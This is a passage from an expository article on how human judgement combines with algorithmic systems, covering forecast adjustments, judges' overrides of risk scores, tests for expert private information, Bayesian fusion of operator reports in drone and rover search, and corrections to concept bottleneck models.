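Downward changes may do better than upward ones partly because of people's motives for raising forecasts. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting research, lists optimism and political interference among the causes of harmful adjustments. A sales team that has planned a promotion wants it to work and has to defend its budget, so it may forecast the sales it hopes for. Few people want to cut a forecast, and they may do so only when they have solid evidence of bad news. This would explain why the large downward changes that Khosrowabadi and colleagues found were rare and accurate, but the field data cannot confirm it.

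The review also mentions double counting and people's tendency to see patterns in random movements. These causes might explain why small changes so often do harm. Fildes and colleagues assumed that people hedge when they are unsure, so they used the size of a change as a rough sign of how reliable the planner thought her information was. A planner who slightly raises a forecast because it looks a bit low probably has no fact like Meehl's broken leg to justify the change. However, large changes are not necessarily safe. At these companies, the bias grew with the size of the change, and the changes that reliably reduced error were those that went in the right direction but not far enough.

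Planners also react to the system's own mistakes. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports two laboratory experiments and an analysis of about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer moving from a traditional forecasting model to an AI system. Planners reasonably lowered forecasts that tended to be too high and raised those that tended to be too low. But they reacted more strongly to errors when the system was labelled as AI, even though its performance was the same and the label gave no information about demand. One of the researchers, John Aloysius, advises planners to adjust forecasts only when they know about a special event that the system has no information about, such as a supplier strike or a competitor's supply problems.

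People can make good use of soft information of this kind in a laboratory. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) describes an experiment in which business students forecast a series and were given both correct and false rumours about its future movements. They used the correct rumours and soon identified the false ones. After a run of false rumours, they temporarily discounted correct ones. A planner at work has a harder job because rumours arrive irregularly and are mixed in with everything else said in meetings.

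Operators are also more useful where the software has less to learn from. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied a retailer of car spare parts whose merchants could overrule a data-driven tool. The overrides significantly reduced the profitability of the tool's decisions overall, but the merchants outperformed the tool on products in the growth stage of their life cycle and underperformed it on mature and declining ones. A growing product's short sales history may be a poor guide to the next few months, whereas a mature product has years of data that the merchant is unlikely to improve on.

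The time horizon also seems to matter. *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023) reports a retail field experiment in which human intervention helped machine-learning forecasts most when the horizon was long and uncertainty was low. It was least likely to help when the horizon was short and uncertainty was high. This is some evidence against the intuition that people are most needed when conditions are volatile. Volatile conditions produce more surprises, but also more random movement for people to misread.

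### Differences between operators

These averages combine people who may have very different skills. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang distinguish between individuals in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of judges who decide whether defendants in a US city should go free before trial. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct, such as a new offence, and recommended release or detention. The judges could see the facts it used and others it ignored, such as details of the current charges and the defendant's mental health. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of those to detain high-risk ones, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

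Measuring whether those overrides helped is hard, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. A lenient judge will also see more misconduct than a strict one simply by releasing more people. The researchers estimated what each judge's misconduct rate would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release, at the same release rate. The actual misconduct rate was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than this estimate. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

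The better judges had about as much experience as the others. In a survey, they said they gave weight to factors the algorithm did not consider, such as substance abuse and the ability to pay bail. The weaker judges appeared to put more weight on demographic factors, including race. They also overreacted to dramatic cases. After hearing that an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent felony while on release, they released fewer people in the following work periods, while the better judges did not. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, but it fits the idea that overrides help when they rest on relevant private information.

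An organisation in this position needs a way to find out where human judgement adds something and to use it only there. The city might have abolished overrides if it had looked only at the average, and so lost the contribution of the best judges. It might also have defended overrides that were mostly noise because the best judges' overrides helped.

### Testing for information that no model has

In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) propose such a test. It starts from a thought experiment about two patients with identical chest X-rays. If a doctor can correctly say which one has a collapsed lung, she must have information that is not in the images. If she can do this across many such pairs, even an algorithm that is more accurate than she is could benefit from her opinion.

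Identical X-rays hardly ever occur, so the researchers replace "identical" with "indistinguishable to the models we could use". They begin by choosing a class of models, which could be eight existing neural networks or every decision tree up to a certain depth. They then divide the cases into groups within which none of those models predicts the outcome to any useful extent. Formally, a group *S* qualifies if, for every model *f* in the class,

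|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y* | *X* in *S*)| ≤ α

where *X* is the data about a case, *Y* is the outcome, and α is a small tolerance. The covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Knowing which group a patient belongs to may say a great deal about her risk, but once the group is known, the models have almost nothing to add.

The next step is to check whether the expert's predictions vary with the outcome inside each group. Suppose a group contains 100 patients, 50 of whom have the disease. The models cannot tell these patients apart, so their best prediction for each one is a probability of about 50%. A doctor says "yes" for 35 of the 50 patients with the disease and 15 of the 50 without it. Her answers have a covariance of 0.10 with the outcome. The covariance would have been zero if she had said "yes" for 25 patients with the disease and 25 without it.

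Finally, the method fits a simple regression of the outcome on the expert's prediction, separately in each group. In the example, it would give a new patient from this group a probability of 70% if the doctor says "yes" and 30% if she says "no". In a group where her answers have no covariance with the outcome, the regression gives them a weight of zero, and every patient's prediction is the group's average. The doctor can therefore influence the prediction for some kinds of patient but not others, without anyone deciding how far to trust her in general.

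Alur and colleagues prove a guarantee about the result. Within each group, and measuring error as the mean squared error,

error using the expert + 4 × covariance² ≤ error of any model in the class + 2α

No model tracks the outcome within the group, so no model can beat the group's average by more than 2α. A regression on the expert's answers reduces the squared error by the squared covariance divided by the variance of her answers. Answers between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most ¼, so the reduction is at least four times the squared covariance. In the example, the error falls from 0.25 to 0.21.

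The same result holds when the expert supplies free text, such as a doctor's notes, instead of a number, provided that another model can turn the text into a well-calibrated prediction.

### The X-ray results

The researchers tried the method on atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. Their class consisted of eight models from the leaderboard of a public competition. They compared these models with three radiologists on 500 X-rays, using the majority vote of five other radiologists as the correct answer. Over all 500 images, the radiologists and the models performed about equally well.

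The models all gave the same answer for 148 of the images (29.6%), and that answer was always that the patient had the condition. In this group, each radiologist's answers correlated more strongly with the truth than any model's. The published rates fit only one breakdown of the group, 106 patients with the condition and 42 without, which gives the following counts.

| | Patients with the condition identified (of 106) | Patients without it cleared (of 42) | Correct answers (of 148) |
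|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight models | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

The radiologists gave hardly more correct answers than the models, and one gave fewer. Their correlation with the truth was higher because giving the same answer every time produces a correlation of zero. Handing these 148 patients to a radiologist would have gained little unless false alarms were especially harmful.

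The radiologists' answers still contained information that the models' answers did not. When Radiologist 1 said "yes", 79% of the patients had the condition, and when she said "no", 49% did. A system that took her answer as an input could lower its estimate for the second set of patients and perhaps suggest another scan, without declaring them healthy. This would be a better use of her weak but informative answer than letting it override the system. The researchers in the X-ray study did not take this step. They used the radiologists' answers unadjusted, so they regard the result as a lower limit on what radiologists could add.

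The radiologists had only the X-ray, so whatever they added came from reading the same image differently. The test cannot distinguish an expert who knows an extra fact from one who draws a better conclusion from the shared data. This may not matter when deciding whether to use the expert's input, but it matters a good deal when deciding what to do next, because a better model might learn to read the image but could never learn what a patient said in the consulting room. The eight models come from a study published in 2021, and newer ones might well tell some of the 148 patients apart.

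A second study by Alur and colleagues shows why average accuracy is a poor guide to whether people have something to add. Participants looked at photographs of groups who had tried an escape room puzzle and guessed which groups had succeeded. A model built from 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages, was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best set of participants. But people's guesses were related to the outcome within every subset of photographs that the decision trees in the chosen class could not usefully tell apart.

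### What the test needs

The method learns from past cases for which someone recorded the data, the expert's prediction and the outcome, but many organisations keep only the final decision. To test its planners, a retailer would have to save the system's forecast and the planner's change separately, preferably with her reason. It could then check, for each type of product, how much of the gap between the forecast and actual sales her changes explain. If sales typically differ from the forecast by half as much as she predicts, the software should halve her adjustments. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found that a debiasing procedure of this general kind improved forecasts that planners had already adjusted.

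Recording the reasons for adjustments may become easier as software makes some of them. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) proposes having an agent based on a large language model revise forecasts through a restricted set of actions, and requiring it to cite evidence for each one. This would leave a record of every change, which manual adjustments often lack.

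Even complete records may not contain the right outcome. A shop that runs out of bread records its sales, not the demand it failed to meet. Judges never find out how the people they detained would have behaved if released. The framework also assumes that the prediction does not affect the outcome. This is true of a diagnosis but less so of a sales forecast, since a shop that expects high demand may put more stock on display and so sell more.

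The small number of cases also limits the test. Only 42 patients in the X-ray group were free of the condition, and the third radiologist's success with them is based on eight people. For two of the other four conditions that Alur and colleagues examined, the results looked similar, but there was too little data to be sure. The problem is worse for rare events. A planner may learn about a factory fire once in three years and otherwise make small, useless corrections. Her record would then justify a weight close to zero, and the filter would discard her report of the fire along with the rest. A sensible system would handle verifiable facts separately, as Meehl's broken leg example suggests.

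A supervisor could make that distinction by hand. *Guiding supervisors in artificial intelligence-enabled forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee, 2025) reports two experiments in which a planner may revise an AI forecast and a supervisor chooses which version to use. The supervisor can ask about the fire, but she may also share the planner's optimism about the next promotion.

People may also change their behaviour once they know that software is filtering what they enter, which could break the method's assumption that the relationship between the expert's predictions and the outcomes stays stable. A planner who discovers that the system halves her upward adjustments can start doubling them, and the weight it learned from her old entries will be wrong. Or she may conclude that her entries are being ignored and stop reporting what she knows. The software would have to keep re-estimating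 its weights, and showing her what it did with each entry and how her earlier ones turned out would help.

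## Combining an operator's observations with a machine's

When an operator reports an observation instead of an adjustment, the software calculates how much it should affect the decision. Someone who spots a suspect on a security camera can tell a search drone "the target is north of the farm" without working out how the drone should change its route. To use this report, the software needs an estimate of how likely the operator would be to make it for each possible location of the target. Engineers therefore treat the operator as an additional sensor that may see places the drone cannot, but whose reports are vague and sometimes wrong.

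The software keeps a probability for every place the target might be, which roboticists call its belief. When the drone's sensor and the operator have both reported, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

new belief ∝ prior belief × likelihood of the machine's reading × likelihood of the operator's report

*p*(*s* | *o*ᵣ, *o*ₕ) ∝ *p*(*s*) × *p*(*o*ᵣ | *s*) × *p*(*o*ₕ | *s*)

Here *s* is the target's location, *o*ᵣ is the robot's reading and *o*ₕ is the human's report. Each likelihood is the probability of getting that reading or report if the target were at *s*. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the software rescales the results to add up to one.

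Suppose the drone has just flown over a town and detected nothing, and the operator reports "north of the farm". The figures below are illustrative.

| Area | Prior belief | Chance that the drone sees nothing | Chance that the operator says "north of the farm" | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North of the farm | 20% | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 76% |
| South of the farm | 30% | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 14% |
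| Town | 50% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 10% |

The report shifts most of the probability to the area north of the farm, but later evidence can still shift it back. If the drone searches that area and finds nothing, the probability that the target is there falls to 49%, given that the drone would miss a target there 30% of the time. A direct order to fly north would have moved the drone without changing any of these probabilities.

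*HARPS* (Human-Assisted Robotic Planning and Sensing; Burks, Ray and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that uses this rule to help a drone catch a moving target.

### When the two reports share evidence

Multiplying the two likelihoods is correct only if the machine's reading and the operator's report are independent given the target's location, so that an error by one does not make the same error by the other more likely. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) calls this an idealised setting, in which neither the person nor the algorithm has access to the other's output beforehand.

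HARPS treats the operator's reports and the drone's detections as independent evidence, but they may not be, because the operator can watch the drone's video and, in the formal model, also knows the drone's current belief. If a shadow in the video looks like the target, both the drone's detector and the operator may report a sighting, and the software then counts one shadow as two pieces of evidence.

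Combining two estimates as if they were independent produces too much confidence in the result when they share information. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of two estimates that each have a variance of 1. Treating them as independent gives a combined variance of 0.5, but if they are copies of each other, the second adds nothing and the variance should still be 1. Covariance intersection, a cautious method that does not assume independence, gives 1. However, it overstates the variance when the estimates really are independent.

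Repeated exchanges make the error grow. *State Estimation* (2026) describes two estimators that take turns sending each other estimates and treat each one they receive as new information. If both start with a variance of 1, the variance falls to 1/2, then 1/3, 1/5 and 1/8, although neither has observed anything new. An operator who looks at the drone's belief map, reports the area where the belief is highest and then looks again could start the same feedback loop.

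Amin and colleagues find that when a person combines their own information with an AI's and ignores a large overlap between the two, using either the person or the AI alone works better. The same problem arises when software combines a person's label for a case with a classifier's probabilities. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021) uses this method and also assumes no overlap. According to *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026), this assumption becomes more likely to fail as the model distinguishes cases more finely.

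As a partial remedy, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that robots sharing data exchange what their latest measurements added, where possible, instead of their full conclusions. An interface can do something similar by asking the operator "What did you see on camera 4?" rather than "Where do you think the target is?" This serves the same purpose as the private information adjustment, since it keeps information the machine already has out of the answer. If the operator also marks which camera she used, the software can discount reports based on the drone's own video.

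### From a sketch to a set of questions

In HARPS, a drone searches for a target in a simulated landscape one kilometre square, with a farm, hills, rivers and a neighbourhood of houses. The drone has only a basic map. The target can drive along the roads, on average faster than the drone flies, or leave them and go on foot. The drone catches the target by coming within 75 metres of it. The operator watches security cameras and gives reports but does not fly the drone.

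*Closed-loop Bayesian Semantic Data Fusion for Collaborative Human-Autonomy Target Search* (Burks, Loefgren and colleagues, 2018) describes an indoor predecessor of HARPS that had a fixed vocabulary of rooms and objects and asked the operator a question at every step. HARPS starts with no place names, and the operator adds them by drawing on the map and typing a label such as "Farm".

To turn each drawing into a likelihood model, the software first finds the convex hull of its points, which is the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around them. It then repeatedly removes the corner where the outline bends least until a preset number remain. In one example, a drawing of 661 points has a hull with 21 corners, which the software reduces to four. This process loses some detail, so a crescent-shaped lake would become a rough quadrilateral that includes the dry land inside the curve.

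From the four-sided shape, the software builds a softmax function, which assigns a probability to each of several labels and makes the probabilities add up to one:

*P*(label *i* | *s*) = exp(*wᵢ* · *s* + *bᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*wⱼ* · *s* + *bⱼ*)

The corners of the shape the operator draws determine the numbers *w* and *b*. For any location *s*, the function gives the probability that someone would describe it as near the farm, or as north, south, east or west of it. The boundaries are gradual, so a spot to the north-east might have an even chance of being called "north" or "east". The software derives all the probabilities from the drawing, so the operator doesn't have to supply any.

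Each label also adds questions the drone can send the operator, such as "Is the target north of the farm?" The operator can answer yes, no or "I don't know". She can also volunteer a statement by choosing "is" or "is not", a relation and a label from a menu.

Two fixed numbers describe how far the software should rely on her. The first is her accuracy, the assumed chance that she picks the right label. With five labels and an accuracy of 90%, a report of "north" favours a spot well to the north over one well to the south by about 36 to 1. At 70%, the ratio is about 9 to 1. In the model, every wrong label is equally likely, so someone looking at a target in the east would mistakenly say "north" as often as "west". Burks and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic.

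The second number is her availability, the assumed chance that she answers a question. The planner loses one point for each question and gains 100 for a capture, so asking is less worthwhile when her availability is low.

The planner solves a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem of choosing actions when the true state of the world is unknown. It cannot work out a complete strategy before the flight because nobody knows what the operator will draw. Instead, at each step it starts from the current belief, simulates many possible sequences of moves, questions and answers, and picks the most promising first action. When a new sketch arrives, the next round of planning treats the enlarged set of questions as a new problem.

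The software plans each leg while the drone is still flying the previous one. It prepares a plan for each reading the drone might get on arrival and spends more time on the more likely ones. In 100 simulated runs, the drone caught the target 85% of the time with this method and 76% with a simpler one that did not anticipate the reading.

### The study with 36 operators

Burks and colleagues recruited 36 people, most of them with no experience of drones. Each person did three hunts of up to 15 minutes, one in each mode, in random order.

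| Mode | Captures | Capture rate |
|---|---|---|
| Operator only answers questions | 28 of 36 | 77.8% |
| Operator only volunteers reports | 32 of 36 | 88.9% |
| Operator does both | 35 of 36 | 97.2% |
| Drone alone | 19 of 40 | 47.5% |

The paper's table gives a capture rate of 45.5% for the drone alone, while its text gives 47.5%. Only the second figure is possible with 40 runs. All three modes did significantly better than the drone alone, but the gap between 32 and 35 captures is too small to show that adding questions to volunteered reports helps. Successful hunts took about five minutes on average in every mode. No participants steered the drone, so the study cannot show whether operators are more useful supplying observations or flying it.

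On average, operators answered 57% of the drone's questions. Some said the questions' irregular timing made them hard to notice and answer promptly. Answering more often did not clearly help. One person who answered 31% of the questions caught the target in 188 seconds, and another who answered 80% caught it in 168 seconds. The mode with only questions may have done worst because an operator who saw the target had to wait for a relevant question.

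More accurate operators tended to catch the target sooner, but accuracy explained only 11% of the variation in their average times. One reason is that a wrong report can still send the drone in the right direction. In one hunt, the operator reported that the target was inside an area called "area1" when it was outside. The drone flew towards the area, asked follow-up questions and caught the target.

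Operators drew between 1 and 14 sketches per hunt. Three of the four hunts with the most sketches failed, with 14, 13 and 11 sketches, although only 13 of all 108 hunts failed. Failure may partly explain the high number of sketches, since a failed hunt lasts the full 15 minutes and leaves more time to draw. But the drone also planned poorly and repeated its routes in these hunts, possibly because it had so many options to consider. Suppose that at each step the drone chooses one of eight moves and can also ask one question, and that each sketch adds five possible questions. With one sketch, there are 48 combinations at each step and about 110,000 sequences over three steps. With 14 sketches, there are 568 combinations and about 183 million sequences.

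The planner could consider only questions about labels near the target's likely locations. The operator could still use her other sketches in her own reports. A cap on sketches would be cruder, because one operator drew nine and still caught the target in under two minutes.

### Reports used as commands

The town in the north-west corner of the map had many roads, and the drone kept drifting back to it, so one operator knowingly gave the drone false reports to draw it away. This worked, and a true report later helped the drone catch the target.

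Steering the drone with false reports was risky because they also changed its belief about where the target was. In the farm example, the drone's empty search of the town would have raised the estimated probability that the target was south of the farm to 43%, but the operator's report of "north of the farm" cut it to 14%. If she had made up the report and the target was actually in the south, the drone would have become less likely to look there.

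False reports would also cause trouble in software that learns how reliable each operator is, as in *Bayesian Online Learning for Human-assisted Target Localization* (2023). Operators in that system draw around the area where they think the target is, and the software updates its estimate of their reliability. If an operator made false drawings to steer the system, the software might later discount her honest ones.

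The operator in the HARPS study could have meant several things, and each needs a different control:

- "The target is not in the town" is an observation. Burks and colleagues say it would have worked as well as the false report. The menu for volunteered reports already included "is not", but the operator would have had to draw and label the town first.
- "Search somewhere else for now" is an instruction. A button such as "avoid this area for five minutes" could send it to the planner as a temporary constraint and leave the belief alone.
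- "You are giving the roads too much weight" is a criticism of how the software predicts movement. The operator could address it by reporting that the target had left the road and was on foot, if that was true.

The operator who named "area1" had a different problem. The menu offered no way to be approximate. Burks and colleagues suggest adding "probably" and "probably not". The software could give these reports a flatter likelihood, so they would shift the belief less than a definite statement would.

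Other participants complained that the drone was ignoring them. They would report the target's position and then see the drone fly somewhere else, sometimes because it was heading for a junction to cut off an escape route. One participant remained puzzled by its movements but found it "quite competent in the end". Those who did poorly often tried to send the drone to particular places, or gave a single report and stopped.

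The software was using the operators' reports, but this was hard to tell from the drone's route. After each report, the interface could show how the probabilities on the map had changed and draw the planned route with a short reason, such as "blocking the east road". Operators could then tell whether the software had misinterpreted their report or had interpreted it correctly and chosen a different route. However, seeing the probabilities makes an operator's next report less independent of the software's estimates, so it becomes more important to ask her what she saw and on which camera.

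### Reports about the wrong object

The accuracy setting in HARPS allows for an operator who says "north" instead of "west", but not for one who correctly describes the location of the wrong object. *Probabilistic Semantic Data Association for Collaborative Human-Robot Sensing* (Wakayama and Ahmed, 2021) deals with this second kind of mistake.

In one simulation, a rover on Mars looks for four rock specimens: one large and one rounded piece of each of two minerals, calcite and pyroxene. An astronaut watches camera images and sends reports such as "some good calcite is near ahead of you". This report omits the shape, so it could refer to either calcite specimen, or the astronaut may have seen a worthless rock. The software calculates the probability of each interpretation and combines the resulting beliefs, weighting each by its probability.

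With a single object, the software only has to decide whether the report is about it. Let *f* be the assumed rate of false reports, *H* the number of possible reports and *m* the probability of this report under the current belief if it is genuine. Then:

probability that the report is false = (*f* / *H*) / (*f* / *H* + (1 − *f*) × *m*)

The new belief is a weighted average of the old belief and the fully updated one. The weight on the old belief is the probability that the report is false, and the updated belief gets the rest. Suppose *f* is 20% and there are ten possible reports. A report that fits the current belief well (*m* = 0.3) has an 8% chance of being false, while a surprising report (*m* = 0.01) has a 71% chance of being false.

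Wakayama and Ahmed compared five ways of handling the reports, with 20 simulated runs of each.

| Treatment of the astronaut's reports | Runs in which the team found all four specimens | Average number found |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0 | 2.4 |
| Trust them all | 0 | 1.4 |
| Give the interpretations fixed, equal weights | 14 | 3.4 |
| Keep only the most probable interpretation | 5 | 2.15 |
| Weigh every interpretation by its probability | 19 | 3.95 |

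Trusting every report was worse than ignoring them all, even though only 10% to 20% were false. A single false report could remove nearly all the probability from a specimen's true location, leaving the rover no reason to go there. Keeping some of the earlier probability estimate allowed the rover to recover.

An operator is most useful when she knows something that contradicts the software's estimate, but the formula is most likely to treat those reports as false. In one of Wakayama and Ahmed's examples, the software gave a correct report a higher probability of being false than a mistaken one, because the mistaken report agreed better with its prior estimate. A second report from another camera would help correct this. The interface could also flag a surprising report and ask the operator to confirm it, though Wakayama and Ahmed point out that such checks add delay and work.

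Designers have to guess the false-report rate. Wakayama and Ahmed found more failures when the software assumed fewer mistakes than the astronaut made, and they advise designers to assume too many mistakes rather than too few. Underestimating the operator's accuracy also worked slightly better in the simulations of HARPS. However, the astronaut in Wakayama and Ahmed's tests was a program that made errors at random, whereas a tired person may repeat the same mistake.

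### Reports in the operator's own words

Menus and sketches limit what an operator can say. By 2020, researchers had begun to use freer descriptions as observations in a search planner (*Spatial Language Understanding for Object Search in Partially Observed City-scale Environments*), and more recent systems use language models to interpret them.

In *Spatial Language Likelihood Grounding Network for Bayesian Fusion of Human-Robot Observations* (Sitdhipol, Sukprasongdee and colleagues, 2025), a person watching security cameras types sentences such as "the bag's not in front of building 5". The language model LLaMA 2 picks out the object, the relation and the landmark, and did so correctly for 97.7% of sentences, although about a third contained a typing error. A separate neural network, trained on judgements from 56 people, then estimates how well the relation fits each point on the map. It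 learned, for example, that "in front of" a building with three entrances could mean an area near any of them.

Across 150 simulated searches, the robot needed an average of 1,054 steps when it combined the person's reports with its own sensor, compared with 2,021 with the sensor alone and 1,804 with the reports alone. The reports were most useful for finding the right area quickly, while the sensor helped where the reports were vague.

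Sitdhipol and colleagues used the language model only for a narrow task. *Language as a Sensor* (Naveen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a general-purpose model also estimates the location. In the paper's example, a robot hears "I left my backpack on the table" in a building with several tables. The paper's system uses a language model to list the possible tables and give each a probability. A smaller model, trained on indoor scenes, then estimates where on or around each table the object might be and how uncertain that estimate is.

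A general-purpose language model was far too confident when it made these location estimates. In familiar scenes, its squared errors were about 24 times as large as its stated uncertainty implied, so it typically missed by about five times the expected distance. The trained model's stated uncertainty was slightly too large in familiar scenes and slightly too small in new ones.

This difference affected the robot's belief about where the object was once it combined the sentence with its camera images. Naveen and colleagues scored that belief on a scale where zero is equivalent to having no idea where the object is. In the 44 runs in which the camera saw the object at least once, the camera alone scored −0.60. Adding the general-purpose models' estimates lowered the score to between −1.85 and −6.22, while adding the trained model's raised it to 3.77. An overconfident estimate can remove so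 much probability from the right place that later images cannot restore it. A false report that the Mars rover trusts completely has a similar effect.

In ten runs in which the camera never saw the object, however, the overconfident estimates scored better than the camera alone, though still below zero. A poor interpretation of the operator's words may therefore improve the robot's estimates when it has no other useful evidence, but worsen them when it does.

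Naveen and colleagues also tested the system on a real four-legged robot in three environments, and the results were in line with the simulations. Like HARPS, their method treats the sentence and the images as independent given the object's location. Their model learns how vague a description is but, unlike Wakayama and Ahmed's method, does not separately estimate the chance that the speaker is mistaken. Spoken reports would also add transcription errors, and Wakayama and Ahmed give the example of "cow sight" for "calcite".

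A system that accepts free wording also needs a map. Naveen and colleagues' system cannot use a sentence about a table that is missing from the robot's map, and it assigns no probability to places outside the mapped area. If the backpack is in an unmapped shed, even a clear report from the operator has no effect. With a sketching tool like the one in HARPS, she could draw the shed first and then report that the backpack is inside.

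## Correcting the intermediate findings of a model

An operator can give a system new input, such as a report that "the target is north of the farm". If the model works in steps that a person can read, the operator can also enter information partway through the calculation. For example, a radiologist may not know how likely severe arthritis is given a knee X-ray, but she can see that the software marked a flaw in the image as a bone spur.

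A concept bottleneck model lets her correct that one finding. The model first predicts a fixed list of named findings from the raw input, such as "bone spurs present", and then predicts the outcome from those findings alone. Researchers call the findings "concepts", and the list is the "bottleneck" because all the information the model uses has to pass through it. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the prediction as

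*ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*))

where *x* is the image, *g* turns it into findings and *f* turns the findings into a predicted outcome *ŷ*. An ordinary neural network goes straight from *x* to *ŷ*, so it has no value for bone spurs that anyone could change.

Suppose, for illustration, that the second stage multiplies each of three findings by a weight, adds the results and subtracts 3. It then converts this score *s* into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

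| | Weight | Model's findings | After the radiologist's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone spurs | 2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Narrowed joint space | 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Calcification | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Score | | 0.8 | −1.0 |
| Probability of severe arthritis | | 69% | 27% |

The radiologist only says that there is no bone spur. She doesn't have to estimate how much the probability should change, as she would with an adjustment, because the model has learned from past cases how much a bone spur matters.

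### Experiments with perfect corrections

Koh and colleagues tried this on two tasks. One was grading arthritis on a four-level scale, using 36,369 knee X-rays and ten findings that radiologists had assessed. The other was identifying 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. Before any corrections, the models graded X-rays about as accurately as an ordinary network, but they misidentified 20% to 24% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

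The researchers then replaced predicted findings with the true values from the datasets. Correcting two of the ten X-ray findings cut the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. The bird models needed several corrections before their accuracy improved much, partly because the researchers corrected attributes in random order and many were irrelevant to the bird being identified.

In later simulations, the benefit varied a good deal. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) corrected every wrong finding in sets of cancer images and measured how often the model ranked a random positive case above a random negative one. That figure rose by 1.1 percentage points for masses, 3.4 for calcifications and 13.9 for lung nodules. All of these experiments assume an expert who knows which findings are wrong and corrects them without error.

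### Corrections by real people

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave such a model to 12 clinicians with dermatology expertise. Each diagnosed ten images as either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 findings and was right about 70% of the images. Clinicians could change each finding with a slider, and seven of them made 93 changes in all.

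The changes generally made the findings more accurate but did not improve the model's diagnoses. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis, so the clinicians were apparently correcting findings that the model gave little weight. Clinicians who used the sliders made the right diagnosis 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who did not. With 12 people, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

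Furby and colleagues did not class 45 of the changes as plain error corrections, because the clinician chose an intermediate value or moved the same slider more than once. Some of these clinicians were probably unsure, and others were testing how the model would react. Software that treats every slider movement as a fact would misinterpret the tests, so an interface should probably have a separate "what if" mode.

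In the largest test with people, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked 363 members of the public to sort emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and 342 to tell two species of sparrow apart (*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*). Each participant judged ten items, and the model got eight of them right. Some participants also saw the model's intermediate findings, six per item.

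| Help from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and findings | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and findings that the participant could change | 83% | 83% |

People who could change the findings did not do significantly better than people who could only see them. About a third of those who could change findings never did. In the sparrow task, those who did were 86% accurate, significantly better than people who saw only the answer. They may have been more careful to begin with, although excluding people who never changed a finding made no such difference in the email task.

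Participants changed 33% of the wrong findings about sparrows and 5% of the right ones. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. If four-fifths of the email findings were right to start with, participants would have changed more right findings than wrong ones. A striped chest is easy to see, but people can reasonably disagree about whether an email conveys "time pressure".

Corrections seem to work better when the user is the authority on the findings. Furby and colleagues cite a document recommender in which people's edits to the software's list of their interests improved the accuracy of its recommendations by 20% to 47%.

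### Experts who are unsure

A slider or a yes/no box also forces a choice on someone who can't tell, for example because the bird's tail is out of view. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, asked 89 online workers to give probabilities for 28 groups of bird features. Entering these probabilities into a model corrected some misidentifications but also introduced new ones. The workers tended to set high probabilities too high and low ones too low.

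Words such as "probably" are no easier to use. Annotators had marked some answers this way in an older set of bird labels. Collins and colleagues replaced the word with a number, and their choice of number sometimes changed the model's accuracy dramatically. Training the model on uncertain labels helped it handle uncertain corrections, but only partly, and too much uncertainty in training made the model worse. Software could also weight each expert's findings by her past reliability, much as the simulated Mars rover weights an astronaut's reports.

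Another approach is to consult the expert only where she is likely to do better than the model. In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) trained models to decide when to leave a finding or the final decision to the expert. For a test on bird photographs, they simulated experts whose mistakes reflected the annotators' recorded uncertainty. Leaving findings to these experts worked no better than leaving only the final decision to them.

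### Findings that carry hidden information

Even a correct answer from a confident expert can do damage if a finding doesn't mean what its name suggests. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a photograph shows a man. During training, its value for "young" came to encode the name of a basketball team, which helped the model predict correctly. This is called leakage, and it can happen because a finding's value is usually a number such as 0.83, which can carry more information than a yes or no.

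*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leaked information about other findings from leaked information about the outcome. In either case, an expert who sets "young" to exactly 1 erases the leaked information along with the error. According to *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), corrections can lower a leaky model's accuracy for this reason. Similarly, Koh and colleagues had found that correcting findings slightly increased the error of an X-ray model they had trained to emphasize the grade much more than the findings.

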